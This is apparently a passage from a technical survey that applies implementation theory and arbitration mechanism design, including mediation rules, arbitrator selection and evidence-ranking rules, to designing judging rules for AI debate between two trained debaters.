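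Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, give the general form of this result. If the possible rankings are varied enough, truth-telling is a dominant strategy under any rule that prescribes a single outcome and that a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium. They conclude that a designer who wants to gain from Nash equilibrium should look for problems in which the possible rankings are more limited. One of their examples is a public project where money enters everyone's preferences additively.

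In fact the list gets shorter. The rule "A unless both want B" is strategy-proof and also satisfies Maskin monotonicity. Any game the judge might use can be written as a table in which debater 1 chooses a row, debater 2 chooses a column, and each cell contains a verdict.

- Take the case where debater 1 wants A and debater 2 wants B. The verdict should be A, so some cell containing A must be an equilibrium. Debater 2 would move to any B in the same row, so that row must be A all the way across.
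- Take the case where debater 1 wants B and debater 2 wants A. Some cell containing A must again be an equilibrium. This time debater 1 would move to any B in the same column, so that column must be A all the way down.
- Now let both want B, and look at the cell where this row and this column cross. It contains A. Debater 2 can move only along a row of As, and debater 1 only along a column of As. Neither can get B alone, so the cell is an equilibrium with the wrong verdict.

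No table can avoid this, so the judge cannot implement the rule in Nash equilibrium. The simplest table for it, in which each debater names a verdict, shows what goes wrong:

| | Debater 2 says A | Debater 2 says B |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 says A** | A | A |
| **Debater 1 says B** | A | B |

Under the rule "A unless both want B", if both debaters want B but each expects the other to say A, neither gains by saying B, and the verdict is A, which neither wants. By symmetry, "B unless both want A" has the same defect. Four of the six rules remain: the two constant ones and the two that follow a single debater.

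Careful reasoners would avoid the bad equilibrium, because it requires both debaters to say A when saying B could never hurt them and might help. Debaters who learn by trial and error might still say A. Maskin and Sjostrom cite work by Cabrales and Ponti showing that evolutionary dynamics can lead to the wrong equilibrium in games that rely on players avoiding such strategies.

Having the debaters move in sequence fixes the rule. Debater 1 goes first and may impose A. If it does not, debater 2 chooses between A and B, and will choose whichever it wants. When debater 1 wants A, it can impose A, and when only debater 2 wants A, debater 2 chooses it. When both want B, debater 1 leaves the choice to debater 2, who chooses B. The verdict is therefore A unless both want B.

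The old bad equilibrium is still possible. If both debaters want B, debater 1 might impose A because it believes that debater 2 would choose A anyway, so it loses nothing by doing so. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out because it requires each debater's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, even points it never reaches. Debater 2's plan to choose A fails this test because debater 2 wants B. Moore and Repullo (1988) developed the general theory of implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Critics object that the theory relies on players knowing everything about each other. This small game does not, because a debater 1 who wants B can safely leave the choice to debater 2 without knowing what debater 2 wants.

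With opposed debaters, though, the repaired rule is still a default for A. If debater 1 wants A, debater 1 imposes it. If debater 1 wants B, debater 2 wants A and chooses it. The verdict is A either way, and in the running example the judge errs 30% of the time.

### Why two debaters are harder than three

A designer can implement many more rules when there are three or more participants. Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), first circulated in 1977, proves that any rule with Maskin monotonicity and no veto power can then be implemented. No veto power means that if everyone except perhaps one person ranks an outcome top, the rule must allow that outcome. Majority voting by three people between A and B has both properties.

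His game asks each participant to announce an outcome, a state of the world and a number. If they all announce the same state and the same outcome, and the rule prescribes that outcome in that state, they get it. If exactly one disagrees, the state the others announced implies a ranking of outcomes for the dissenter. The dissenter gets its proposed outcome only if that ranking places the proposal no higher than the consensus outcome, so nobody gains by breaking a true consensus. If the disagreement is wider, the numbers determine whose proposal wins. Anyone can then win by changing their number, so such disagreement is an equilibrium only when nearly everyone already has their favourite outcome.

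All this depends on identifying a lone dissenter. When there are only two debaters and their reports conflict, nobody can tell who lied. Suppose debater 1 reports that A is correct and debater 2 reports that B is correct. Debater 2 is lying if A is correct, and debater 1 is lying if B is correct. To discourage both lies, the judge needs an outcome that is no better for debater 2 than verdict A and no better for debater 1 than verdict B. But if debater 1 wants A and debater 2 wants B, only verdict A meets the first condition and only verdict B meets the second. A coin toss meets neither, because each debater prefers it to losing.

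A third debater would remove this obstacle. The judge could disregard a single dissenting report, so no debater could change the verdict alone, and honest reporting by all three would be an equilibrium. For the same reason, it would also be an equilibrium for all three to tell the same false story. If the debaters' rankings do not depend on the state, the judge still cannot exclude such equilibria, because of Maskin monotonicity.

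For two participants, Maskin and Sjostrom describe the extra requirement as the existence of an outcome for the crossing cell that punishes whichever of the two has lied. Moore and Repullo, in *Nash Implementation* (1990), and Dutta and Sen, in *A necessary and sufficient condition for two persons Nash implementation* (1991), worked out exactly which rules a designer can implement with two participants. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) restates Moore and Repullo's condition for two as the three requirements that apply to larger groups, plus one like the requirement for the crossing cell.

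In many economic problems the requirement is easy to meet, because the designer can leave both parties with nothing. The void debate does the same job for "A unless both want B", provided that both debaters always rank it last:

| | Debater 2 insists on A | Debater 2 accepts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 insists on A** | Void | A |
| **Debater 1 accepts B** | A | B |

When both debaters want B, each does better to accept B whatever the other does, and the verdict is B. When only one wants A, the other does best to accept B whatever the first does, so the one who wants A insists and gets it. When both want A, there are two equilibria in which one debater insists and the other accepts, and each equilibrium gives A. Debaters who both want A also have an equilibrium in which they choose at random, which sometimes leads to a void debate or to B, so the table works fully only if the debaters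 do not randomise. The judge must also be willing to void a debate that it could have decided. If the debaters are opposed, the verdict is again always A.

Few rules can be implemented unless there is an outcome that both debaters are known to dislike. Hurwicz and Schmeidler (1978) and Maskin proved that if two participants might hold any strict ranking of the outcomes, then every Nash-implementable rule that never chooses an outcome when both strictly prefer another is dictatorial. Maskin and Sjostrom's proof generalises the argument about rows and columns. For each outcome, one of the participants must be able to obtain it whatever the other does. Otherwise there would be some cell from which neither could reach it, and that cell would be a bad equilibrium when both rank the missing outcome first and the cell's own outcome second. It must also be the same participant for every outcome.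 If participant 1 could always obtain A and participant 2 could always obtain B, there would be no equilibrium when participant 1 wanted A and participant 2 wanted B. So one participant can always obtain any outcome and is therefore a dictator. Unlike the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result applies even with only two outcomes.

Sequential games can implement more rules. Vartiainen (2007) characterised which ones in *Subgame perfect implementation*, but according to Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, that characterisation covers three or more participants and the problem for two remains open. Echenique and Núñez solve it for one compromise rule, which chooses the outcome that makes the less satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. They measure a participant's satisfaction with an outcome by the share of all possible outcomes that the participant likes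 no better.

The compromise rule lacks Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the outcomes are the points from 0 to 1, and each person wants the outcome to be as close as possible to an ideal point. With ideal points at 0 and 1, the compromise is 1/2. If the second person's ideal point moves to 1/2, then 1/2 has not fallen in anyone's ranking, but the compromise moves to 1/3. So no game can implement the rule in Nash equilibrium. Echenique and Núñez propose a sequential game that implements it in subgame-perfect equilibrium, under mild conditions on the preferences. The first player offers a set of outcomes. The second player either picks one of them or rejects the offer and counteroffers a set at least as large. The first player must then choose from the counteroffer.

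A judge can use this game by letting the debaters bargain over the probability of verdict A. Suppose debater 1 wants that probability high and offers every value from 0.5 to 1. Debater 2 can accept 0.5. If it rejects the offer, its counteroffer must also cover at least half the scale, so its best counteroffer is every value from 0 to 0.5, from which debater 1 will choose 0.5. If debater 1 instead offered only the values from 0.6 to 1, debater 2 could reject them and offer the values from 0 to 0.4, leaving debater 1 with at most 0.4. The debaters therefore settle on 0.5 whichever answer is correct. This compromise treats them equally, but in the running example the judge still errs 50% of the time, as with a coin toss.

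## Arbitration rules with a compromise or a right to refuse

Mediators and arbitrators often don't have to pick a winner. They can declare a draw or refer the case to someone else, and sometimes a party walks out. A third outcome like these gives the parties room to compromise, and a party that can bring it about alone can also threaten to do so.

Most research on arbitration rules with a compromise or a right to refuse concerns settlements, where the aim is to satisfy the parties rather than find out who is right. The rules below therefore deal with what the parties want.

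### When either party can walk out

Kesten and Özyurt (2018), in *Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mediation*, begin with the smallest possible case. Two parties can settle on x1 or x2. If either refuses the mediator's proposal, both get an outside option o, such as going to court. Everyone knows that party 1 prefers x1 to x2 and that party 2 prefers x2 to x1, but only the party itself knows where it ranks o. Each party would accept at least one of the settlements, so it has two possible rankings:

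- Party 1 is either flexible (x1, then x2, then o) or firm (x1, then o, then x2).
- Party 2 is either flexible (x2, then x1, then o) or firm (x2, then o, then x1).

The mediator asks each party whether it is flexible or firm, and wants a rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and acceptable. A rule is efficient if no outcome other than the one it picks would suit one party better and the other at least as well. It is acceptable if neither party would prefer o to the outcome it gets. Economists call this individual rationality.

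Efficiency and acceptability settle three of the four cases:

| | Party 2 flexible | Party 2 firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 flexible** | ? | x2 |
| **Party 1 firm** | x1 | o |

If both parties are firm, no settlement is acceptable to both, so the outcome is o. If only party 1 is firm, it would refuse x2, and both parties prefer x1 to o, so the outcome must be x1. Likewise, if only party 2 is firm, the outcome must be x2.

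No entry in the remaining cell makes the rule strategy-proof. If the entry is x1, a flexible party 2 can claim to be firm and get x2 instead. If the entry is anything else, a flexible party 1 can claim to be firm and get x1. Tossing a coin between x1 and x2 is worse because both parties then gain by claiming to be firm. So no rule has all three properties, and Kesten and Özyurt note that this also holds with more than two settlements.

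A mediator can have any two of the properties by giving up the third. "Always x1" is strategy-proof and efficient, but a firm party 2 would refuse it. "Offer x1 to party 2, and choose o if it refuses" is strategy-proof and acceptable, but it chooses o when party 1 is flexible and party 2 is firm, although both would accept x2. Tossing a coin when both are flexible is efficient and acceptable, but a flexible party can gain by pretending to be firm when its opponent is flexible.

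The coin may still work if the mediator requires only that honesty be best on average. Suppose a flexible party values its preferred settlement at 1, the other settlement at v and the outside option at 0, and believes its opponent is equally likely to be flexible or firm. If it is honest, it expects 0.5 × (1 + v)/2 + 0.5 × v, or 0.25 + 0.75v. If it bluffs, it gets its preferred settlement from a flexible opponent and nothing from a firm one, so it expects 0.5. Honesty is better if v is more than one third. Kesten and Özyurt report that efficient and acceptable rules meeting this weaker requirement exist when the parties are risk-averse enough.

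### Disputes that are not exactly opposed

With more than two settlements, the parties may agree about some of them. Kesten and Özyurt give this example with five:

- Party 1 ranks them x1, x2, x3, x4, x5.
- Party 2 ranks them x3, x5, x4, x2, x1.

Both parties prefer x3 to x4 and to x5. If the mediator deletes x4 and x5, party 1 ranks the rest x1, x2, x3, and party 2 ranks them in the reverse order.

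The same deletion works for any dispute in which the parties have strict rankings and different favourites. It removes every outcome that is worse for both parties than some other outcome. The parties disagree about any two outcomes that remain, because if both preferred one, the other would have been removed. Their rankings of the remaining outcomes are therefore exact reverses of each other.

Results about opposed preferences therefore cover more disputes than they seem to, but a judge should be careful about deleting outcomes. The judge must know both debaters' rankings to do so, and may delete the right answer, because a verdict that both debaters dislike, such as "the question cannot be settled", can still be correct. An outcome that both dislike can also be useful as a threat, as the void debate was in the previous section.

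### Trading concessions on a second issue

A party can gain by bluffing in the two-by-two table because it loses nothing by insisting on its favourite when the opponent is flexible. Kesten and Özyurt give insisting a downside by adding a second issue. In a dispute between an employee and a former employer, for example, the parties might negotiate over both a reference letter and compensation.

The parties also have opposed rankings on the second issue, where party 1 prefers y1 to y2 and party 2 prefers y2 to y1. Everyone knows that both would rather settle this issue than leave it open. The mediator now offers two packages, (x1, y2) and (x2, y1), so that whoever wins the main issue loses the other. Suppose that a party who finds both packages acceptable likes the second issue enough to prefer the package in which it wins there. The table becomes:

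| | Party 2 flexible | Party 2 firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 flexible** | (x1, y2) | (x2, y1) |
| **Party 1 firm** | (x1, y2) | o on the main issue |

When both parties are flexible, party 2 could still get x2 by claiming to be firm, but it would lose y2. It prefers (x1, y2) to (x2, y1), so it has no reason to bluff. Party 1 gets the same package whether it claims to be flexible or firm. Putting (x2, y1) in the top left cell would work equally well.

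The rule depends on two assumptions about the parties. First, a party never accepts a package that includes an unacceptable settlement on the main issue, however good the rest is. Second, between acceptable packages, a gain on the second issue at least makes up for the matching loss on the main one. Economists call the second assumption logrolling, after the trading of votes in legislatures. It can hold even when the second issue matters much less than the main one. In one of Kesten and Özyurt's examples, a party values the three settlements on the main issue at 100, 98 and 90, and those on the second at 20, 12 and 10, so even its worst settlement on the main issue is worth 4.5 times as much as its best on the second. If the best settlement on each issue is paired with the worst on the other, and the two middle ones are paired together, each package is worth 110, so the party never loses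 by trading.

With five settlements on each issue, there are five packages: (x1, y5), (x2, y4), (x3, y3), (x4, y2) and (x5, y1). Party 1 accepts x1 and everything down to some limit, and party 2 accepts x5 and everything up to some limit. Under Kesten and Özyurt's "constrained shortlisting" rule, each party reports its limit. The rule selects the middle package if both accept x3, and otherwise the acceptable package closest to the middle. A dash means that no settlement on the main issue is acceptable to both, so they get the outside option on that issue and y3 on the other.

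| Party 1 accepts | Party 2 accepts x1–x5 | x2–x5 | x3–x5 | x4–x5 | x5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x1–x5** | (x3, y3) | (x3, y3) | (x3, y3) | (x4, y2) | (x5, y1) |
| **x1–x4** | (x3, y3) | (x3, y3) | (x3, y3) | (x4, y2) | – |
| **x1–x3** | (x3, y3) | (x3, y3) | (x3, y3) | – | – |
| **x1–x2** | (x2, y4) | (x2, y4) | – | – | – |
| **x1 only** | (x1, y5) | – | – | – | – |

Suppose party 1 accepts x1 to x4 and party 2 accepts x2 to x5. If both are honest, they get (x3, y3). If party 1 claims to accept only x1 and x2, the outcome changes to (x2, y4), which is better for party 1 on the main issue but worse on the second issue. By the logrolling assumption, party 1 does not gain. If it claims to accept only x1, the parties reach no settlement on the main issue.

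The mediator can also run the rule as a conversation by asking party 1 for its limit and then giving party 2 a menu, which always includes the outside option. If the limit is x3 or earlier, the only other choice is the package containing that limit. If the limit is later, the other choices are all the packages from (x3, y3) to the one containing the limit. Kesten and Özyurt's 2018 description has a shorter menu, with only the middle package, the package at party 1's limit and the outside option. This shorter menu does not always lead to the outcome in their table. If party 1 accepts everything and party 2 accepts only x4 and x5, party 2 has to choose (x5, y1) from the shorter menu, but the outcome in the table is (x4, y2).

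Many other rules have the three properties. Kesten and Özyurt prove that each of them amounts to fixing an order of priority for the packages, then choosing the highest one that both parties accept. One order always favours party 1 and another always favours party 2. To compare the rules, they square each party's rank for each part of a package and add the four squares. The middle package scores 4 × 3² = 36, its neighbours 40 and the two extremes 52. Constrained shortlisting has the lowest total over all the cells in which the parties can settle, so it is the most even-handed rule by this measure.

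*Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, 2025), a published version of this work, describes the full family of rules with the three properties and identifies this kind of trading, now called "quid pro quo", as necessary and sufficient for such rules to exist. The online appendix (Kesten and Özyurt, 2024) applies the idea to a sale. A buyer and a seller each privately value a good at 0.2 or 0.6. If they trade, they also have a surplus of 0.4 to divide. When the seller values the good at 0.2 and the buyer at 0.6, the rule sets a price of 0.4 and splits the surplus equally. A seller who falsely claims a value of 0.6 raises the price by 0.2 but loses its 0.2 share of the surplus. If the buyer values the good at 0.2, the same lie prevents the sale.

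This solution fails if each party's ranking of the outside option is private on both issues. Either party could then misrepresent this ranking on either issue, and Kesten and Özyurt prove that no rule has all three properties. In *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*, Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2026) have registered laboratory experiments that compare how people behave under automated rules for one and two issues with how they behave in free bargaining.

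A second issue does not help a judge who wants the truth, unless the parties' limits depend on which answer is correct.

### Choosing an arbitrator from a list

Instead of a settlement, the parties may have to agree on the person who will decide their case. de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, compare two ways of choosing one name from a list with an odd number of candidates. With five candidates, they work as follows:

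- Under veto-rank, which arbitration agencies commonly use, each party secretly vetoes two candidates and ranks the other three. Among the candidates nobody has vetoed, the one with the lowest total rank wins. A lottery breaks ties.
- Under shortlisting, which de Clippel and colleagues propose, one party names three candidates and the other picks one of them.

Suppose party 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e and party 2 ranks them e, d, c, b, a. If they are honest under veto-rank, party 1 vetoes d and e, party 2 vetoes a and b, and only c, the middle candidate, is left. Neither party can gain by changing only its own vetoes, because the candidates it prefers to c are vetoed by the other party. Under shortlisting, party 1 does best to name a, b and c, from which party 2 picks c. Any other list of three would include d or e, and party 2 would pick one of those. If party 2 goes first, it names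 c, d and e, and party 1 picks c.

Two opposed debaters choosing from five grades of verdict would settle on the middle one, just as they settle on 0.5 in the previous section's bargaining game.

Honesty is less safe under veto-rank when the rankings are not exactly opposed. Suppose party 1 still ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, but party 2 ranks them c, b, d, e, a.

1. If both are honest, party 1 vetoes d and e, and party 2 vetoes e and a. That leaves b and c.
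2. Party 1 ranks b second and c third. Party 2 ranks c first and b second. Each candidate has a total of 4, so a lottery decides between them.
3. If party 1 vetoes c and d instead, only b is left. Party 1 prefers b to an even chance of b or c, so it gains by misreporting.

Party 1 can do this because it expects party 2 to veto e, so its own honest veto of e would be wasted.

Under shortlisting, the party that picks from the list has no reason to misreport. The party that names the list should include the candidate it likes most among the other party's top three, along with the other party's bottom two. In this example, party 1 would name b, e and a, and party 2 would pick b. If party 2 went first, it would name c, d and e, and party 1 would pick c. Because the order can change the outcome, de Clippel and colleagues suggest tossing a coin to decide who goes first. A party that doesn't know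 its opponent's ranking can name its own top three, which guarantees it at least its middle candidate.

De Clippel and colleagues require a procedure to be efficient and to give neither party a candidate below the middle of its ranking. No procedure in which both parties move at once achieves this in every Nash equilibrium, because of the difficulty with two participants described in the previous section. They prove that, among two-move procedures in which the second party sees the first party's move, only the outcomes of shortlisting meet both requirements, whichever party goes first.

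### How people played the two procedures

de Clippel and colleagues tested both procedures on 158 undergraduates at New York University, 70 under veto-rank and 88 under shortlisting. The students chose among five options worth $1.00, $0.75, $0.50, $0.25 and nothing, with the values depending on the player. Each student played 40 rounds against randomly changing opponents, in four blocks of ten. The rankings changed from block to block, and different groups faced them in different orders. In the table, a bad outcome is one that was inefficient or below the middle of someone's ranking.

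| Rankings of the two players | Honest under veto-rank | Bad outcomes, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, shortlisting | Bad outcomes if players chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d e / e d c b a | 50% | 27% | 18% | 80% |
| a b c d e / b a c d e | 43% | 9% | 3% | 60% |
| a b c d e / c b a d e | 31% | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| a b c d e / e c a b d | 26% | 21% | 10% | 60% |

Shortlisting did better with all four pairs of rankings, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the third. Players who misreported under veto-rank chose their misreports deliberately. With the second pair of rankings, for instance, 69% of them played a best reply to an honest opponent.

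The first row matters most for opposed debaters, and shortlisting's advantage there depended on experience. Among students who faced these rankings in their first ten rounds, veto-rank missed the middle option 41% of the time and shortlisting 21%. Among those who faced them in their last ten, veto-rank missed it 11% of the time and shortlisting 13%. Most of the late misses under shortlisting came from four students who repeatedly chose against their own interests. This experiment gives little reason to prefer either procedure when players are practised and strictly opposed.

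In the third row, the players' feelings about fairness led some of them away from the predicted choices. Both ranked b second, so it was a natural compromise, but the first player could leave it out and offer a, d and e. The second player should then have picked a. In de Clippel and colleagues' 2012 draft, 19% of the second players who received such a list picked d or e instead, which left both players worse off. Perhaps expecting this, 42% of first players put b on the list. A debater that cared only about its own reward would not retaliate this way, but a designer would have to test whether a trained debater cares only about its own reward.

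Real parties to arbitration often have rankings that are far from opposed. The same draft examines 750 disputes between public employers and unions in New Jersey from 1985 to 1996, in which each side vetoed three of seven arbitrators. Parties with strictly opposed rankings should never veto the same person, yet the vetoes overlapped in 87% of cases. Random vetoes would overlap in about 89% of cases (31 in 35), so the two sides' vetoes look almost unrelated. Evidence about how arbitrators are chosen in practice may therefore be a poor guide to debates in which the designer assigns the debaters opposite sides.

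### What should happen if the parties refuse

A mediator might discourage refusal by making the outside option, o, unpleasant. This works completely in the two-by-two table, where neither party is firm if everyone knows that both rank o last. The rule "always x1" is then strategy-proof, efficient and acceptable.

Anbarci and Celik (2025), in *Ideal Default for Resolving Disputes Efficiently*, reach a different conclusion about disputes such as child custody. The outcome is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of time a child spends with one parent. Each parent has a private ideal share and likes an outcome less the further it is from that ideal. An arbitrator asks both parents for their ideals, then chooses the outcome that is best for the two together and may order one to pay the other. Either parent can refuse, and then a default share applies without payment.

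The arbitrator wants each parent to expect to do at least as well by taking part as by refusing, and to do best on average by being honest. The payments must also add up to zero. Requiring honesty to be best only on average is weaker than strategy-proofness, but all three conditions can be met together only if the gain from choosing a better outcome than the default is large enough to pay the parents for revealing what they want.

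Anbarci and Celik show that a default of 0 or 1 never allows this. The best default lies in between, and is the outcome that best suits the parents who are hardest to persuade to take part. Moving the default away from what those parents want would make them easier to persuade, but other parents would then become the hardest. This doesn't happen in the two-by-two table because the outside option there can be bad for everyone, whereas every possible default on Anbarci and Celik's scale is some parent's ideal.

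They get an exact answer when a parent's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from its ideal. The efficient outcome is then halfway between the two ideals, and the only default that works is halfway between the ideals the arbitrator expects the parents to have. Suppose the arbitrator expects ideals of 0.3 and 0.7, so the default is 0.5. If the parents report 0.5 and 0.7, the outcome is 0.6. In the simplest version of the rule, parent 1 receives

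((0.7 − 0.3)/2)² − ((0.5 − 0.7)/2)² = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03

from parent 2. Parent 1 is paid because its ideal is closer to what the arbitrator expected of the other side.

This recommendation is sensitive to its assumptions. Anbarci and Celik prove that no fixed default works for a class of preferences in which parents mind getting too little time more than getting too much, or the reverse. If the default can be random, the best one is a lottery between 0 and 1, which people who dislike risk would find unattractive. The advice to choose a default that suits the most reluctant parties therefore holds only for fixed defaults. A rule can also make honesty a dominant strategy, but the payments then balance only on average, so someone outside the dispute must cover the shortfalls.

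This model doesn't cover debaters with opposed preferences, even when they can refuse. If everyone knows that one wants 0 and the other wants 1, the arbitrator has no private ideals to discover.

### Draws, refusals and referrals in AI debate

A trained debater usually has no right to refuse. After the judge's verdict, the training process assigns the reward whether or not the debater would rather have stayed out. A designer can therefore drop the requirement that the outcome be acceptable, and the first impossibility no longer applies. That leaves rules such as "always x1", whose errors have already been calculated.

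The impossibility returns if a debater can void the debate by declining a side and the judge doesn't know how much each debater minds a void. If the debaters want only their reward, the designer can control how much they mind a void by choosing the rewards. With a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a void debate, both debaters are firm and every debate is void. If the reward for a void debate is lower than for a loss, both are flexible and neither has a reason to refuse.

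A draw worth half a win keeps the debaters' interests exactly opposed, so the copying argument from the previous section still applies if both debaters know the answer and can only make statements.

A referral can do better, because how much the debaters like it may depend on the truth. In the running example, the judge has a test that is right 80% of the time. The judge asks each debater to concede or insist, and runs the test only if both insist. The judge then follows the result and fines the loser half the value of a win. If exactly one debater concedes, the other wins, and if both concede, the verdict is A.

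Suppose A is correct. If both insist, debater 2 has a 20% chance of winning 1 and an 80% chance of losing 0.5, for an average of −0.2, so it does better to concede and get 0. Debater 1 expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 from a referral, so if debater 2 insists, debater 1 prefers insisting to conceding. When B is correct, the positions are reversed. Every equilibrium gives the right verdict, and the judge never has to run the test.

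The judge's error therefore falls to zero from 20%, the best it could do by running the test alone. The fine makes this possible because the loser of a referral pays it and the winner does not receive it, so the debaters' interests are no longer exactly opposed. Both debaters must know the answer, know how reliable the test is, and care about the fine. They must also believe the judge will carry out the referral if neither concedes. With these payoffs, the fine must exceed a quarter of the value of a win. With a smaller fine, the debater on the wrong side would do better to insist and hope the test is wrong.

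## Rules that count evidence the judge can check

The copying argument against cheap talk fails if debater 2 might have a proof of B. When A is correct, debater 2 has no such proof, so it cannot copy what it would do if B were correct and it had one. Heckett and Conitzer built a general model of debates in which the truth limits what each side can submit.

### Scenarios, submissions and error

A scenario fixes which debater should win and what each debater can submit, though either can always submit nothing. The judge knows the list of scenarios and the probability of each, but not which one holds. The judge commits to a table that gives the probability of each verdict for every pair of submissions, and the debaters then submit at the same time. Each wants only to win, so if they know each other's options, they play a zero-sum game in each scenario. The value of that game to the debater who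 should lose is the probability of a wrong verdict, and the error is the average of this probability over the scenarios.

The running example has three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Debater 1 can submit | Debater 2 can submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct | 0.70 | nothing | nothing |
| B is correct and debater 2 has a proof | 0.18 | nothing | the proof, or nothing |
| B is correct and debater 2 has no proof | 0.12 | nothing | nothing |

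The debaters have the same options in the first and third scenarios, so every rule gives verdict A with the same probability p in both. The error is therefore at least 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.12 × p, which is lowest when p = 1, where it equals 12%. The rule already given for this example, "B if debater 2 shows a proof, otherwise A", has an error of exactly 12%, so no rule has a lower error.

### Two economists and a politician with little time

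Heckett and Conitzer's main example is harder, because both sides always have valid evidence. A politician wants to know whether past minimum wage increases went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know the whole history, and one wants an increase while the other opposes it. They can draw on 200 historical periods, such as "Japan, 1960–1980". The politician believes that 40 of these periods contain an increase, and that 32 of the 40 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician considers each economist equally likely to be the one with 32.

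The politician has time to check eight cases, so each economist cites four. An economist who cites a case that does not support their side loses immediately.

Both economists can always find four good cases, so the politician learns nothing from seeing them do it. If the politician could check nine cases from one economist, the problem would disappear, because the side with eight could not supply a ninth. With only four from each, the economists differ in how much choice they have, since the stronger side can pick its four cases in 35,960 ways and the weaker side in 70.

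A judge can measure that choice by rewarding something irrelevant. Heckett and Conitzer suggest preferring countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has no bearing on wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have one that fits.

### Ranking every submission in advance

The random-ranking rule applies this idea to all submissions at once. Before the debate, the judge publishes a single random ranking of every possible submission by either debater. The debater whose submission ranks higher wins.

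Each debater should submit the highest-ranked item it has. This is a dominant strategy because nothing the opponent does can make a lower-ranked item a better choice, so the debater doesn't need to know anything about the opponent's evidence.

The weaker economist wins only if the top item among all those available to either side is one of its own. There are 35,960 + 70 = 36,030 available items, each equally likely to be on top, so

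error = 70 / 36,030 ≈ 0.19%

This is an average over all possible orders, so at least one order does at least this well. The calculation does not depend on which periods support which economist, so a judge who draws the order at random needs no opinion about that.

Most of the accuracy comes from asking for several cases together. The same formula gives these errors for other numbers of cases:

| Cases each side cites | Choices for the side with 32 | Choices for the side with 8 | Error |
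|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |
| 5 | 201,376 | 56 | 0.03% |

The low error also depends on the lopsided split. If the 40 cases divided 21 to 19, the economists would have 5,985 and 3,876 choices, and the rule would pick the side with fewer cases 39% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the rule counts evidence without weighing it. If the right side had eight careful studies and the wrong side had 32 poor ones, the wrong side would win almost every time. A debater who could pass off one case as several would also gain. Before using the rule, a judge has to define what counts as a valid case so that the correct answer usually has more of them.

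### Highlighting a few submissions

If the debaters know each other's options, the judge can do better still. In the highlighting rule, the judge highlights each possible submission by each debater with a small probability, about 1 in 222 in this example. For every pair of highlighted submissions, one from each debater, the judge tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins. The judge then publishes the highlights and the results of the coin tosses. A highlighted submission beats one that isn't highlighted, and if neither submission is highlighted, the judge tosses a coin.

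On average, the economist with 35,960 choices has about 162 highlighted ones, while the economist with 70 has about 0.3. The weaker economist has none 73% of the time, and the stronger one then wins with any highlighted submission. If the weaker economist has two, each of the stronger economist's 162 has a one in four chance of beating both. The chance that none of them does is (3/4)^162, far less than one in a billion, so the stronger economist can almost certainly find a submission that beats both and win.

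Heckett and Conitzer use a general formula to show that some rule of this kind errs at most 0.0035% of the time. Averaging directly over the number of highlighted submissions each side might have gives an error of about 0.00002%.

The stronger side has no dominant strategy under the highlighting rule, because its best choice depends on what the weaker side might submit. The stronger economist, for example, can pick its winning submission only if it knows which highlighted submissions the opponent has. But as the imbalance grows, the error falls faster than any fixed power of the ratio between the two sides' numbers of choices, whereas under the ranking rule it falls roughly in inverse proportion to that ratio.

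Both rules are hard to write out in full. Before anyone knows which periods support which economist, each economist has about 65 million possible submissions, so the full table of verdicts has about four quadrillion cells. A judge would instead have to publish a short procedure for computing the order or the highlights. Heckett and Conitzer leave open when debaters would respond well to such a compressed rule. The ranking rule is easier for debaters because each has to search only its own options.

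### When extra evidence makes the judge worse off

If the debaters know each other's options, giving one debater more options can never hurt that debater under a fixed rule. This is no longer true when the options are private.

Suppose there are three possible submissions: rock, paper and scissors. The side that should lose holds one of them at random, and the side that should win holds exactly the one that beats it. The judge can apply the usual rules of the game and never err. If the side that should win instead holds all three, it can no longer infer what its opponent holds, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that every rule then errs at least one time in six.

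The general version has m possible submissions. The side that should win holds all of them, and the side that should lose holds a random n. The error is then at least n/2m under any rule. To show this, they give the losing side a strategy:

1. It works out how it would play if both sides held all m submissions, and picks a submission accordingly.
2. If it holds that submission, which happens with probability n/m, it plays it. Otherwise it submits nothing.
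3. It therefore wins at least n/m as often as it would in the full game. The two debaters' chances of winning the full game add up to one, and each debater is equally likely to be the one that should lose, so on average the wrong side wins at least n/m × 1/2 of the time.

In the same games, the ranking rule errs at most n/(m + n) of the time, less than twice this minimum. A judge may therefore lose little accuracy by using the ranking rule when debaters know only their own evidence. Some games are also hard when the options are common knowledge, but the corresponding bound, (2n − m)/2m, is positive only if the side that should lose has more than half as many options as its opponent.

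### Finding a good rule and keeping to it

Heckett and Conitzer show that a computer can find the error of any given rule in time that grows moderately with the size of the full description of the debate. Finding the best rule is harder, at least for debates small enough to write out. Even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. In their proof, they turn a logic puzzle, in which variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, into a debate that has an error-free rule exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

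A designer also cannot restrict the search to deterministic rules. When the judge has only the debaters' stated rankings, a lottery over rules never beats the best rule in it. With evidence, a random verdict can help. Add a fourth submission, a joker, to rock, paper and scissors, and suppose that:

- in 90% of cases, each side holds one of the original three, and the side that should win holds the one that beats the other;
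- in 6% of cases, the side that should win holds rock, paper and scissors, and the other side holds those three and the joker;
- in 4% of cases, the side that should win holds only the joker, and the other side holds rock, paper and scissors.

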